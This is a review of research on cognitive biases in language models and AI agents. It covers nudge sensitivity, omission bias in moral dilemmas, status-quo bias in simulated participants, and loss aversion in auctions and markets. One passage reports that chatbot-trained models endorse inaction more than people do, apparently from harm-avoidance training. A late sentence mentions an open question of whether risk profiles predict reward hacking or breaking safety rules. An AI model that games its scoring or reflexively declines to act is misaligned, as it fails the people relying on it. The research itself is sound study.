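Accepting the default was also a good strategy. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned about 179.5 points per game when the game offered a default. People earned 174.9, which was not significantly less, and perfect play would have earned about 183.6. Without a default, GPT-4o mini earned 143.0, less than the 150 points for choosing at random, because it used so many points to uncover cells. A model that plays this badly without a default has good reason to accept one, so its high acceptance rate alone doesn't show a bias.

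Unless the prompt included examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default basket at the start, yet it often chose that basket later. It had to select the basket actively by then, so inaction can't explain the choice. The default offer probably worked as a hint about which basket was good.

People followed the nudge much less often in another part of the study, which makes the comparison with models clearer. When the game suggested a basket at the start and uncovered its largest cell for free, people chose that basket 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. In other games, the game suggested a new basket after the player had chosen one. People switched 34% of the time. Five of the eight models switched significantly more often, while Gemini 1.5 Flash (13%) and o3-mini (15%) switched less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (43%) did not differ significantly from people.

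A model with a strong preference for the current state would have kept its first choice. Most of these models gave it up, sometimes for a worse basket, so the recommendation influenced them more than their earlier choice did. The human rates of 37% and 34% are low enough to show whether models exaggerate the human tendency, and these results support the description "hypersensitive" better than the default test does.

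Cherep and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on how many cells most of them uncovered. Including 12 games played by people in the prompt brought GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro closer to the human pattern of uncovering cells. In the default test, six of these games offered a default, which the players accepted in three and declined in three, so the examples showed people declining far more often than they really did. Neither change removed the models' sensitivity to nudges.

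*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) is the journal version of the work. It covers fourteen models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. Misleading nudges are more revealing than helpful defaults, because a player who follows them loses points.

### Agents in an online shop

In the prize game, models read a table as text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models that operate a web browser by reading the screen and clicking. In a simulated online shop, 3,600 agents built on six models bought groceries for a meal with friends. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices.

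Some agents saw an unmarked shop, others found one product in each category already selected, and a third group saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Within each group, half the agents had one set of products as the target, and the other half had the opposite set. Any advantage of a particular product therefore cancels out, and agents that ignore the nudge should choose the target half the time.

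In the unmarked shop, the agents chose the target about 50% of the time. The default raised that share to 92% for agents without reasoning and 86% for agents with reasoning set to high. The table shows how often the agents chose the preselected product. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, except those for Claude Haiku 4.5, which are the actual shares.

| Model | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
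|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

Reasoning eliminated the default effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash and weakened it in GPT-5.4, but made little difference in GPT-5.4-mini or the two Claude models. The average across models does not show this large variation.

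The satisfaction label was even more effective, at 96% without reasoning and 98% with it. GPT-5.4-mini followed it more often with reasoning (99%) than without (91%). Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges influence an agent. But the user had asked only for the agent's "preferred product", with no budget or dietary needs, so the label's information about quality was the one useful fact the agent had. An agent that reasons more should probably give that fact more weight.

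Following the default is harder to justify, although an agent with no reason to prefer either product loses nothing by keeping the preselected one. Keeping it also saves a click, whereas agents in the unmarked shop had to click a product, so the test can't separate the effect of preselection from that of inaction. A stricter version would require a click in every case and give the user a requirement, such as lactose-free milk, that the preselected product doesn't meet.

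Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the human shoppers did in the German experiment they adapted. They changed the language and purpose of that experiment, so the comparison is approximate. The result still matters to anyone who delegates shopping to an agent, because shops can choose which products to preselect.

### Inaction in moral dilemmas

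People facing a moral dilemma often prefer to do nothing, even when acting would help more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas.

Thirteen of the problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In these, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. The other nine were conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than people.

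Some of the dilemmas concerned whether to legalise a controversial practice. In these, doing nothing keeps the current law, so a preference for inaction and a preference for the current state lead to the same answer. A researcher could separate the two preferences by adding a version in which the law will change automatically unless somebody stops it.

The models' answers also depend on how a question is worded. 404 Media describes a dilemma in which you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. The models often answered "no" to both, which is contradictory.

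A tendency to say "no" can look like a preference for inaction if every question asks about acting. Suppose a model says "yes" to leaving the call 20% of the time and "no" to staying on it 60% of the time. In the first wording it endorses helping 20% of the time, and in the second 60%. If the wording shifts the answer equally in both directions, then

underlying support for acting = (20% + 60%) / 2 = 40%

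shift towards "no" = (60% − 20%) / 2 = 20 percentage points

A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that the model preferred inaction 80% of the time, when the balanced figure is 60%.

In a second study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues tested logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again preferred inaction, and they also tended to answer "no", which people did not. GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards "no", according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. A third study found both tendencies in everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

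Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as minor as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. A test of inaction therefore needs to vary the option labels as well as the meaning of "yes".

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version trained as a chatbot preferred inaction and leaned towards answering "no". The version with only its initial training on text showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This is evidence against the idea that the models simply copied omission bias from human writing. Training a chatbot to avoid harm may teach it to avoid endorsing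 drastic actions, but they compared versions of only one model family, so this may not be true of others.

Three of these studies included GPT-4o. It leaned away from the current option in business decisions, always accepted the default basket, and was in the group of models that favoured inaction in moral dilemmas. A single status-quo bias can't easily explain all three results. The first two could come from following apparent recommendations, and the third from caution learned in chatbot training.

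### Predicting other people's choices

Some researchers want models to reproduce human biases so that simulated participants can stand in for real ones. In early work on language models as simulated economic agents, the economist John Horton gave Samuelson and Zeckhauser's budget problem to GPT-3 in 2023. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, describe Horton's study as the closest to their own. Unlike Horton, they placed the decision inside a conversation and compared the models with particular people.

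Pilli and Nallur had 1,100 participants talk to a chatbot about a topic such as music and then answer a neutral or status-quo version of the budget, investment or academic-job problem. They gave GPT models each person's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision, and asked the models to answer as that person.

The experiment used three levels of instruction. The minimal one told the model it was a participant in a research study, and the natural one told it to answer as a human would in everyday life. The third told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, including status-quo bias.

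The table compares people with GPT-4.1 after a simple conversation. It uses Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. A value of 2.78 could mean that 99% choose an option when it is the status quo and 1% choose it when the alternative is.

| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, minimal | GPT-4.1, natural | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
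| Budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Academic jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models reproduced human biases with precision, and GPT-4.1 did get a perfect precision score with the first two instructions. But this score measures only whether a significant bias appeared in the same problems as in humans, not its size. In the job problem, GPT-4.1's effect was about six times as large as the human one. A simulation that used these answers would predict that almost nobody changes jobs, although 30% to 53% of the participants did.

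After a more demanding conversation, with arithmetic and details to remember, GPT-4.1's effect in the budget problem fell from 1.50 to 0.89 with the minimal instruction, while the human effect hardly changed (0.78 and 0.79).

The paper's human results for the investment problem are inconsistent. In its table of choices, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk company when it was the status quo, but 22% did when the high-risk company was. This would be a very large status-quo effect, but the reported effect is 0.08, which makes sense only if the table swaps the two companies' figures in one condition. A swap is the most likely explanation, because the text describes choices as barely changing. If the table is correct, however, people did show the bias in this problem, and the apparent agreement with GPT-4.1 is in doubt.

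A companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), adds three framing problems and three open models. With the minimal instruction, GPT-4.1 matched the presence or absence of a human bias in 75% of the twelve combinations of problem and conversation. The newer GPT-5 matched only 33%, but 67% when told to be biased. Telling GPT-4.1 to be biased lowered its score to 58%, because it then showed biases that people did not.

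The models were no better at predicting individuals. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 72% of choices in the budget problem, but 73% of the participants chose the equal split, so always guessing that option would have done as well. In the investment problem it was right 76% of the time. If the table does contain the labelling mistake, always guessing the moderate-risk company would also have been right 76% of the time. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' side of the conversation with random text, accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 seems to have predicted what people in general would choose, making little use of what each person said.

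Predicting a bias is different from having it. A model that has learned about status-quo bias could correctly predict that a professor will stay in their current job, and still recommend moving or choose to move in the professor's place. A model with a strong bias could predict badly if it assumed everyone shared it. Accurate predictions therefore show what a model has learned about people, and its own preferences need a separate test.

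The investment problem suggests how much a model's choices can depend on whether it is given a person to imitate. When GPT-4.1 received only the text of the problem, its choices agreed with the participants' in 28% of cases. Since there were only two options, it usually chose the one that the participant had rejected. Agreement rose to 62% when the prompt included demographic details and an instruction to act as a participant, and to 76% when it also included the conversation.

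Pilli and Nallur also found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still showed status-quo bias when they received only the text of the problems. This is better evidence that the models themselves are biased, but the problems are well known and were probably in their training data. The problems also describe the reader as a professor or an investor, so the models may still have been answering for an imagined person. A better test would use new problems and ask the same model, in separate sessions, what it would choose, what it would advise and what it expects most people to choose. If the model has its own bias, it should favor the status quo in the first answer even when it expects other people to switch.

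## Bidding and trading tasks

Most of the experiments so far recorded a single answer to a hypothetical choice. In auctions and simulated markets, fixed rules turn a model's bids and orders into payoffs, and in a market each trade also changes what the model can do next. If loss aversion affects how models act in these tasks, they might bid too low or be reluctant to sell at a loss.

### Paying as a loss in an auction

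In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid in a second-price sealed-bid auction. Each of three bidders learns what the item is worth to them, a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, and submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid, and earns the item's value to them minus that price. The others earn nothing.

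In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. If it is worth $30, bidding $25 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, and then you miss an item you could have bought for less than its value. Bidding $35 matters only when the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, and then you win but pay more than the item is worth to you. The strategy is also best for cautious bidders, because a truthful bid can never produce a net loss. Any gap between bid and value is therefore an error, while the prices people set for a mug in an endowment-effect experiment can't be judged this way because there is no known correct price.

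Under the standard rules, the models bid $2.67 too little on average, ranging from about $0.50 for Claude to $5.30 for Gemma. Zhu and colleagues then described the same payoffs in other ways. The loss version gave the bidder a starting sum equal to the highest possible value and presented every outcome as a loss from it. The endowment version also gave a starting sum and presented the payment as a deduction from it.

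| Description of the payoffs | Mean error (bid minus value) | Mean size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2.67 | 3.13 |
| Gains only | −2.51 | 3.06 |
| Losses from a starting sum | −3.44 | 3.73 |
| Payment deducted from an endowment | −3.40 | 4.00 |
| Comparison of buying and selling prices | −2.17 | 2.46 |

The two columns use slightly different baseline samples. After correction for testing twenty prompts, neither the loss version nor the endowment version had a significant effect on the size of the errors (q = 0.93 and 0.10). Claude's bids moved closer to its values under the loss version, while the other three models' bids moved further away.

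Zhu and colleagues say the extra underbidding is the opposite of what a naive application of loss aversion would predict. They don't spell out the prediction, but presumably a bidder who sees every outcome as a loss would bid higher, since winning the item makes up for part of that loss.

Another form of loss aversion predicts lower bids. If a bidder counts the item as a gain of v and the payment p as a separate loss with weight λ, winning is worthwhile only if v is greater than λp, so the best bid is v/λ. The values average $24.50, so a mean error of −2.67 corresponds to a λ of about 1.12, and the errors in the loss and endowment versions correspond to about 1.16. Even under this model, changing the wording had a very small effect.

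The models' written plans suggest a simpler cause. In many of them, the model aimed to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but not in this auction. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the item's value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. A reminder that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, reduced the mean size of the errors from $3.20 to $1.95, though this result falls just short of significance with the same correction for twenty prompts. If the errors came from a real dislike of paying, the reminder should not have made much difference.

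Underbidding also shrank when the auction had several steps. In an ascending auction, where the price rises from zero and each bidder decides at every price whether to stay, the models' mean errors were between −$0.10 and −$1.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of only 3 cents in the sealed-bid version, but restating the payment rule as a "price to win" raised Claude Sonnet 5's error to $8.70. In those runs it often calculated the best bid for an auction in which winners pay their own bid, a mistake unrelated to losses.

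### Selling winners and holding losers

To measure the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners too early and holding losers too long, researchers usually compare two proportions, a method that *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) describes as the classic one:

PGR = gains realised / (gains realised + gains on paper)

PLR = losses realised / (losses realised + losses on paper)

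The disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments more readily than losing ones, is measured as the proportion of gains realized (PGR) minus the proportion of losses realized (PLR). An investor who sells three of twenty winning shares and two of twenty losing ones has a PGR of 15% and a PLR of 10%, a difference of 5 percentage points. *Exploring investor behavior in Bitcoin* (2020) recounts that the economist Terrance Odean found this effect in the accounts of 10,000 customers of a trading platform.

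Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for the effect in markets where every trader was a language model. They tested fourteen models, and each market had either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two models. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and kept notes from one round to the next. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 20 periods, the market bought back every share for 14 units. A share was therefore worth 14 units throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash.

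Ouyang and Sui compared each trader's orders when the latest price was above its average purchase price (a paper gain) with its orders at other times. A paper gain raised the chance that the trader was a net seller by 5.0 percentage points, or by 3.9 points after they adjusted for differences between rounds and between markets. When they also controlled for the trader's own price forecasts, these figures fell to 1.6 and 3.3 points, respectively. This is a modest change in behaviour, although Ouyang and Sui call the effect pronounced. Their estimates pool all the models.

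The forecasts matter because a trader who expects prices to reverse will sell after a rise and hold after a fall even without loss aversion. The researchers also set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14, which is what a share is worth, and told the traders so. For a trader who had bought no more shares, a paper gain therefore meant that the price was above 14, and selling an overpriced share is sensible. The forecasts may not fully account for this, since a trader can expect the price to keep rising and still prefer to sell while it is above 14. A cleaner test would be to tell each trader, at random, that it had paid 10 or 18 for its original shares, then compare orders in the same market and round.

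Even a genuine disposition effect would be little evidence about λ. A trader whose share has fallen can sell at a certain loss or hold and risk a larger loss for the chance of a smaller one. If the trader can at best break even by holding, λ cancels out, as in the loss version of the $1,000 and $2,000 problem, and a curved value function is enough to make the trader hold the share.

In records of real-money trading, LLM agents often kept a winning position until it became a losing one, which does not look much like selling winners early. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents run by their own company, one of which traded customers' cryptocurrency through 3,505 accounts. At some point in their first 24 hours, 43.2% of positions were at least 3% in profit, and 49.3% of those positions closed at a loss.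 A simple rule that sold at preset prices would have earned 0.39% more per position. These figures do not test for the disposition effect, because they don't compare how readily the agents sold winners and losers. The agents' behaviour could reflect a reluctance to realise losses or just poor timing.

### Model markets and human markets

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used almost the same market but reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In human markets of this kind, the share price often rises far above its true value of 14 and then crashes. The models generally priced the share close to that value, and Henning and colleagues warned against using model traders to imitate people.

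| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 14 |
| Trading periods | 30 | 20, after 3 practice periods |
| Human comparison | 19 markets under nearly the same conditions | None |
| Main evidence | Market prices and forecasts | Individual orders, forecasts and market prices |
| Squared pricing error, GPT-4o | 0.79 | 27.6 |
| Squared pricing error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 18.5 |

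The square root of each squared error gives the typical distance of prices from 14. For GPT-4o, this distance was about 0.9 units in the first study and about 5.3 in the second. For the average human market price, it was about 21 units (a squared error of 429.8). The models' bubbles were therefore much smaller than the human ones in both studies, even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had the largest squared error in Ouyang and Sui's markets (113.8).

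It is harder to explain why the same two models priced so differently. The prompts and the number of periods differed. Chance may also have contributed, because a small early price rise can lead traders to forecast further rises and buy. When Henning and colleagues put all six of their models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the third.

Accurate prices do not rule out a disposition effect. Traders who sell whenever the price exceeds the 14 units they paid will push it back towards 14, so a human bias could make this market look more rational. Ouyang and Sui found some support for this. When they instructed every trader to be more loss averse, the average price fell from 16.96 to 14.09, almost exactly the true value. A prompt that discouraged loss aversion had no detectable effect (16.80), perhaps because the traders had little to begin with.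 The market's closeness to 14 is therefore poor evidence that λ is either high or low.

### Looking at the results too often

Myopic loss aversion is the tendency to take less risk when judging investments over short periods. In the standard experiment, which Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published in 1997, participants repeatedly decide how much of a small sum to bet. They have a two-thirds chance of losing the bet and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times its size. One group decides and sees the result every round, while the other does so only once every three rounds.

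Under loss aversion, the first group should bet less. If value is otherwise linear, the possible gain from a single $1 bet has a weight of 0.83 (2.5 × 1/3) and the possible loss has a weight of 0.67λ, so the bet is attractive only if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, the possible totals are a loss of $3 (probability 8/27) and gains of $0.50 (12/27), $4 (6/27) and $7.50 (1/27). The gains have a combined weight of 1.39 and the loss has a weight of 0.89λ, so the three bets together are attractive if λ is below 1.56. A person with a λ of 1.4 would refuse the bets one at a time but accept them together. GPT-4o, with the λ of 1.09 that Yechiam and Tarabeih measured, should bet in both cases.

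Myopic loss aversion seems robust in people. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion*, consistently found it with larger samples and more realistic investments. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) separately varied how often people made decisions and how often they saw results, and concluded that only the frequency of decisions mattered.

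There is much less evidence for models. Wang's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited* (2025), repeats the Gneezy and Potters experiment with DeepSeek-based agents and reports that they showed myopic loss aversion when they received frequent feedback. One thesis on agents from a single developer is weak support for a general claim. The human results suggest that a good test must also separate feedback from decisions.

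Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles* that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was more risk-averse when a gamble would be played once and more risk-seeking when it would be repeated, as people are. But repeating a favourable gamble makes an overall loss less likely, so a sensible investor with no loss aversion could also prefer the repeated version. The experiment also did not vary how often the models saw their results. A sound study of myopic loss aversion in language models still seems to be missing.

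### Does λ predict what a model does?

Nobody has shown that a model's λ from one-shot lotteries predicts how it will bid or trade. Yee and Koh (2026) come closest in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, which measured both λ and the disposition effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model six investor profiles, such as a rational investor or one who found losses particularly painful, and simulated 100 investors per profile.

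With the rational profile, the average λ was 1.12 and the disposition score was 0.06. With profiles designed to induce the biases, these figures rose to 3.00 and 0.21. Across all models and profiles, the two measures correlated at 0.42, which Yee and Koh interpret as evidence that one trait underlies both.

The profiles can explain the correlation without any such trait. Telling a model that losses are painful should make it both refuse more gambles and hold on to more losing shares. To test whether λ predicts trading, researchers would need to compare different models under the same neutral prompt, or simulated investors within one profile. Even the low baseline λ partly reflects an instruction, since the rational profile tells the model to decide by expected value. The disposition task was also a single portfolio choice, not a sequence of trades.

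The disposition scores are also hard to interpret. Yee and Koh compare them with a human benchmark of 1.60, which looks like the ratio of PGR to PLR. On that scale, 1 means no effect, and 0.06 would mean that the models sold losing shares far more readily than winning ones, but Yee and Koh describe 0.06 as almost no effect. A tendency to sell losing shares would match the results of Malberg and colleagues, although they also used a questionnaire.

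Choices in repeated tasks also depend on factors that λ does not measure, such as how often losses occur. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks and learns their payoffs by experience. In the usual version, decks C and D earn the same on average, but C has frequent small penalties and D has rare large ones. Most of C's penalties roughly cancel the win on the same card, so a loss-averse player who judges each card separately should prefer C. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o preferred D under all 19 prompt versions.

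The reference point can also move during a task. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines over many rounds. In their written reasoning, the models tended to adopt a new reference point after a loss and use it to justify a more aggressive bet. Some also treated their winnings as separate from their original money and took more risks with them. A trader whose balance rises from $100 to $130 and then falls to $120 may treat this as a $10 loss or a $20 gain, and a λ measured with single coin tosses can't predict which.

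It is equally uncertain whether such measurements predict riskier behaviour outside markets. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) built risk profiles from models' choices between bets, but left it to future research to test whether those profiles predict reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) or breaking safety rules.

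## What makes a model look loss averse or not

Text placed before a set of coin tosses can change a model's λ, as it did when Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o an abstract about loss aversion. The form of the question can also change the result. In a second study from 2026, most models rated gains as stronger than equal losses, yet treated the two almost alike when choosing between bets.

### Rating gains and losses one at a time

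Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg ran the second study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, on nine chat models and one base model, which has had only the initial training on text. Their prompt described a game in which the model picks one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning a stated sum and otherwise getting nothing. They asked how the model would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and used a matching prompt to ask about losing the same sum.

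The sums ran from £0.20 to £12. Each question had its own prompt, so the model had no other amount or earlier answer to compare it with. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's ratings:

rating = β_gain · x^ρ_gain for a gain of £x

rating = −β_loss · x^ρ_loss for a loss of £x

Here β_gain and β_loss are the sizes of the fitted ratings for £1, and the two ρ values are exponents like those in prospect theory. For the nine chat models, the exponents lay between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from human choices. Doubling the sum raises the rating by 84% with an exponent of 0.88, but by only 11% with an exponent of 0.15. GPT-4o mini's ratings hardly depended on the amount, since winning £12 scored only about 13% higher than winning 20 pence.

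The table gives the fitted ratings for £1, together with the λ that the researchers estimated from each model's choices in a separate task.

| Model | Rating of a £1 gain | Rating of a £1 loss | λ in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | −29.8 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | −13.4 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | −21.3 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 nano | 26.7 | −23.0 | 1.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | −17.2 | 1.19 |
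| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | −8.0 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | −23.3 | 1.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | −15.3 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | −12.7 | 1.08 |

Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size, the reverse of loss aversion. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally strongly. The models therefore differ from people, but by less than a comparison with λ = 2.25 would suggest, because that figure comes from choices rather than ratings.

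A scale that stops at 50 compresses the responses to large amounts, which could explain some of the low exponents. It can't by itself explain the gap between gains and losses, since it gives both the same range. Marks and Vollberg did not repeat the test with an open-ended scale.

### Rating them together

GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated the sums in two other conditions. In the memory condition, the questions still came one at a time, but each prompt included the model's earlier answers. In the joint condition, all the outcomes appeared in one numbered list and the model rated them in a single reply.

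| | Separate prompts | Earlier answers in view | One list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano: exponents for gains, losses | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano: ratings of £1 gain, loss | 26.7, −23.0 | 20.8, −16.2 | 1.6, −1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5: exponents for gains, losses | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.5: ratings of £1 gain, loss | 18.4, −15.3 | 11.0, −12.5 | 4.6, −5.9 |

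With an exponent of 1, twice the money would produce twice the rating. Both models came close to this when they rated the whole list. The gap between gains and losses did not shrink as consistently. In the memory condition, GPT-5 nano still rated gains more strongly than losses at £1, but it rated losses more strongly above about £10. Its gap vanished in the joint condition. Kimi K2.5 had no significant gap in the memory condition and a small one in the direction of loss aversion in the joint condition, where its fitted ratings for £10 were about 42 for a gain and −44 for a loss.

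The joint results are weaker evidence than they appear from the exponents, because in 25 of 30 runs GPT-5 nano copied the amounts as its ratings, answering 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Copying gives a straight line without any judgement about how the money would feel. The joint condition let the model compare amounts, but it also changed the answer format to a numbered list, which may encourage copying. The memory condition kept the format the same and the exponents still rose, but its averages combine very different runs. In some, the ratings formed a nearly straight line, and in others they barely changed with the amount.

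The researchers then repeated the test with a story about shares. The model is asked to imagine seeing that a share has risen or fallen by some percentage, without remembering whether it owns the share, and to rate how it would feel to find out that it does. In separate prompts, Kimi K2.5 rated a 1% rise at about 18 and a 1% fall at about −11, while GPT-5 nano rated them at about 17 and −10. The exponents were between 0.26 and 0.43 in separate prompts, between 0.52 and 0.68 with earlier answers in view, and at least 0.98 in the list. This time the gap between gains and losses was not significant either with earlier answers in view or in the list. The replication makes it less likely that the effect depends on one odd prompt, but it used the same two models.

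Training a chatbot to be agreeable might make its answers about good news more enthusiastic, so Marks and Vollberg tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B. It also had a very low exponent (about 0.07) and rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss (36.9 against 28.3). They suggest that the asymmetry comes partly from the training text, because people use positive words more often than negative ones. The result is preliminary because it comes from a single base model and an older prompt that left out the 50% chance, and gains were stronger in only 62% of the model's runs. The provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so the researchers could not test it again.

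### Why the ratings do not carry over to choices

In the choice task, the models picked between a gamble and a sure amount. A third of the questions used mixed gambles, which had both a possible gain and a possible loss. On these, seven of the nine models had an estimated λ between 1.03 and 1.19. The other two chose erratically. GPT-4o mini had the lowest λ, 0.88, and took more than half of the gambles that were worth less on average than the sure amount. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, 1.59, but it turned down most gambles whether they were good or bad, and prospect theory fitted its choices poorly.

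Gemini 3 Flash looks recklessly gain seeking when its attitude to losses is measured from its ratings, but almost neutral when it is measured from its choices. Its fitted ratings were 38 for winning £1 and −30 for losing £10, so a program that added up the ratings would accept a coin toss to win £1 or lose £10. When Gemini itself chose, it took no more than a tenth of the gambles with the lower expected value.

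Marks and Vollberg point out that the two tasks also differ in how much comparison they allow. A choice always presents at least two outcomes together, and comparison also weakened the asymmetry in the ratings. The mismatch therefore does not prove that a model uses separate values for feelings and decisions.

They also tested whether a model's ratings helped to predict its choices. The useful case is the memory condition, where the ratings were in the prompt when the model chose. For GPT-5 nano, a formula based on money alone predicted the choices much better than one based on ratings. For Kimi K2.5, the formula based on ratings predicted choices better than a single money formula fitted to all the runs together, but worse than money formulas fitted to each run separately. The ratings may have done well only because they captured differences between runs. These results are not solid evidence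 that reported feelings influence choices.

Traces of loss aversion also remained in the choices when comparison was possible. Kimi K2.5's λ, estimated from all its choices, was 1.07 in separate prompts, 1.18 with earlier answers in view and 1.28 in the list. GPT-5 nano's λ never exceeded 1.04.

If an agent asks a model to score each possible outcome in a separate prompt and then picks the plan with the best total, the distorted ratings could affect its decisions. Asking the model to compare the plans directly would probably be safer.

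### Copying the people in a report

Yechiam and Tarabeih studied a different influence, accounts of other people's choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject six coin tosses. Each toss offered a gain of $6 on one side and a loss of between $2 and $7 on the other. Half of the sessions described loss-averse people, and half described gain-seeking people.

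| Possible loss | Accepted, loss-averse report | Accepted, gain-seeking report |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 60% | 100% |
| $3 | 50% | 90% |
| $4 | 45% | 85% |
| $5 | 40% | 80% |
| $6 | 25% | 65% |
| $7 | 0% | 40% |

The model then decided for itself whether to accept each toss, and the researchers calculated λ from the loss at which it stopped accepting. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse report and 0.94 after the gain-seeking one. GPT-4o's averages were 1.26 and 1.07.

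Qwen seems to have copied the majority's answer in nearly every session. In the loss-averse report, $4 is the smallest loss that most people refused. A session in which the model accepts the $3 loss and refuses the $4 loss scores 1.75, and Qwen averaged 1.74. In the gain-seeking report, most people refused only the $7 loss, which corresponds to a score of 0.93. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but stayed much closer to expected value.

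Most of the gap between 0.94 and 1.74 comes from the loss-averse report, which led Qwen to refuse a coin toss to win $6 or lose $4, worth $1 on average. The gain-seeking report changed Qwen's behaviour less. A model that follows expected value and accepts the break-even toss also scores 0.93, and Qwen's choices were already slightly gain seeking in a later experiment without any report.

Some sessions attributed the percentages to 10,583 people and others to 43. This made no detectable difference to either model's choices, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying that ignores statistics. But even a sample of 43 is informative. If people were evenly divided on the break-even toss, three quarters of a group that size would refuse it only about once in a thousand tries. A careful reader would still trust the larger sample more, and the models' choices showed no sign of this.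 The more basic problem is that the reported percentages changed the answers at all, since how much weight a model should give to losing $4 doesn't depend on either sample.

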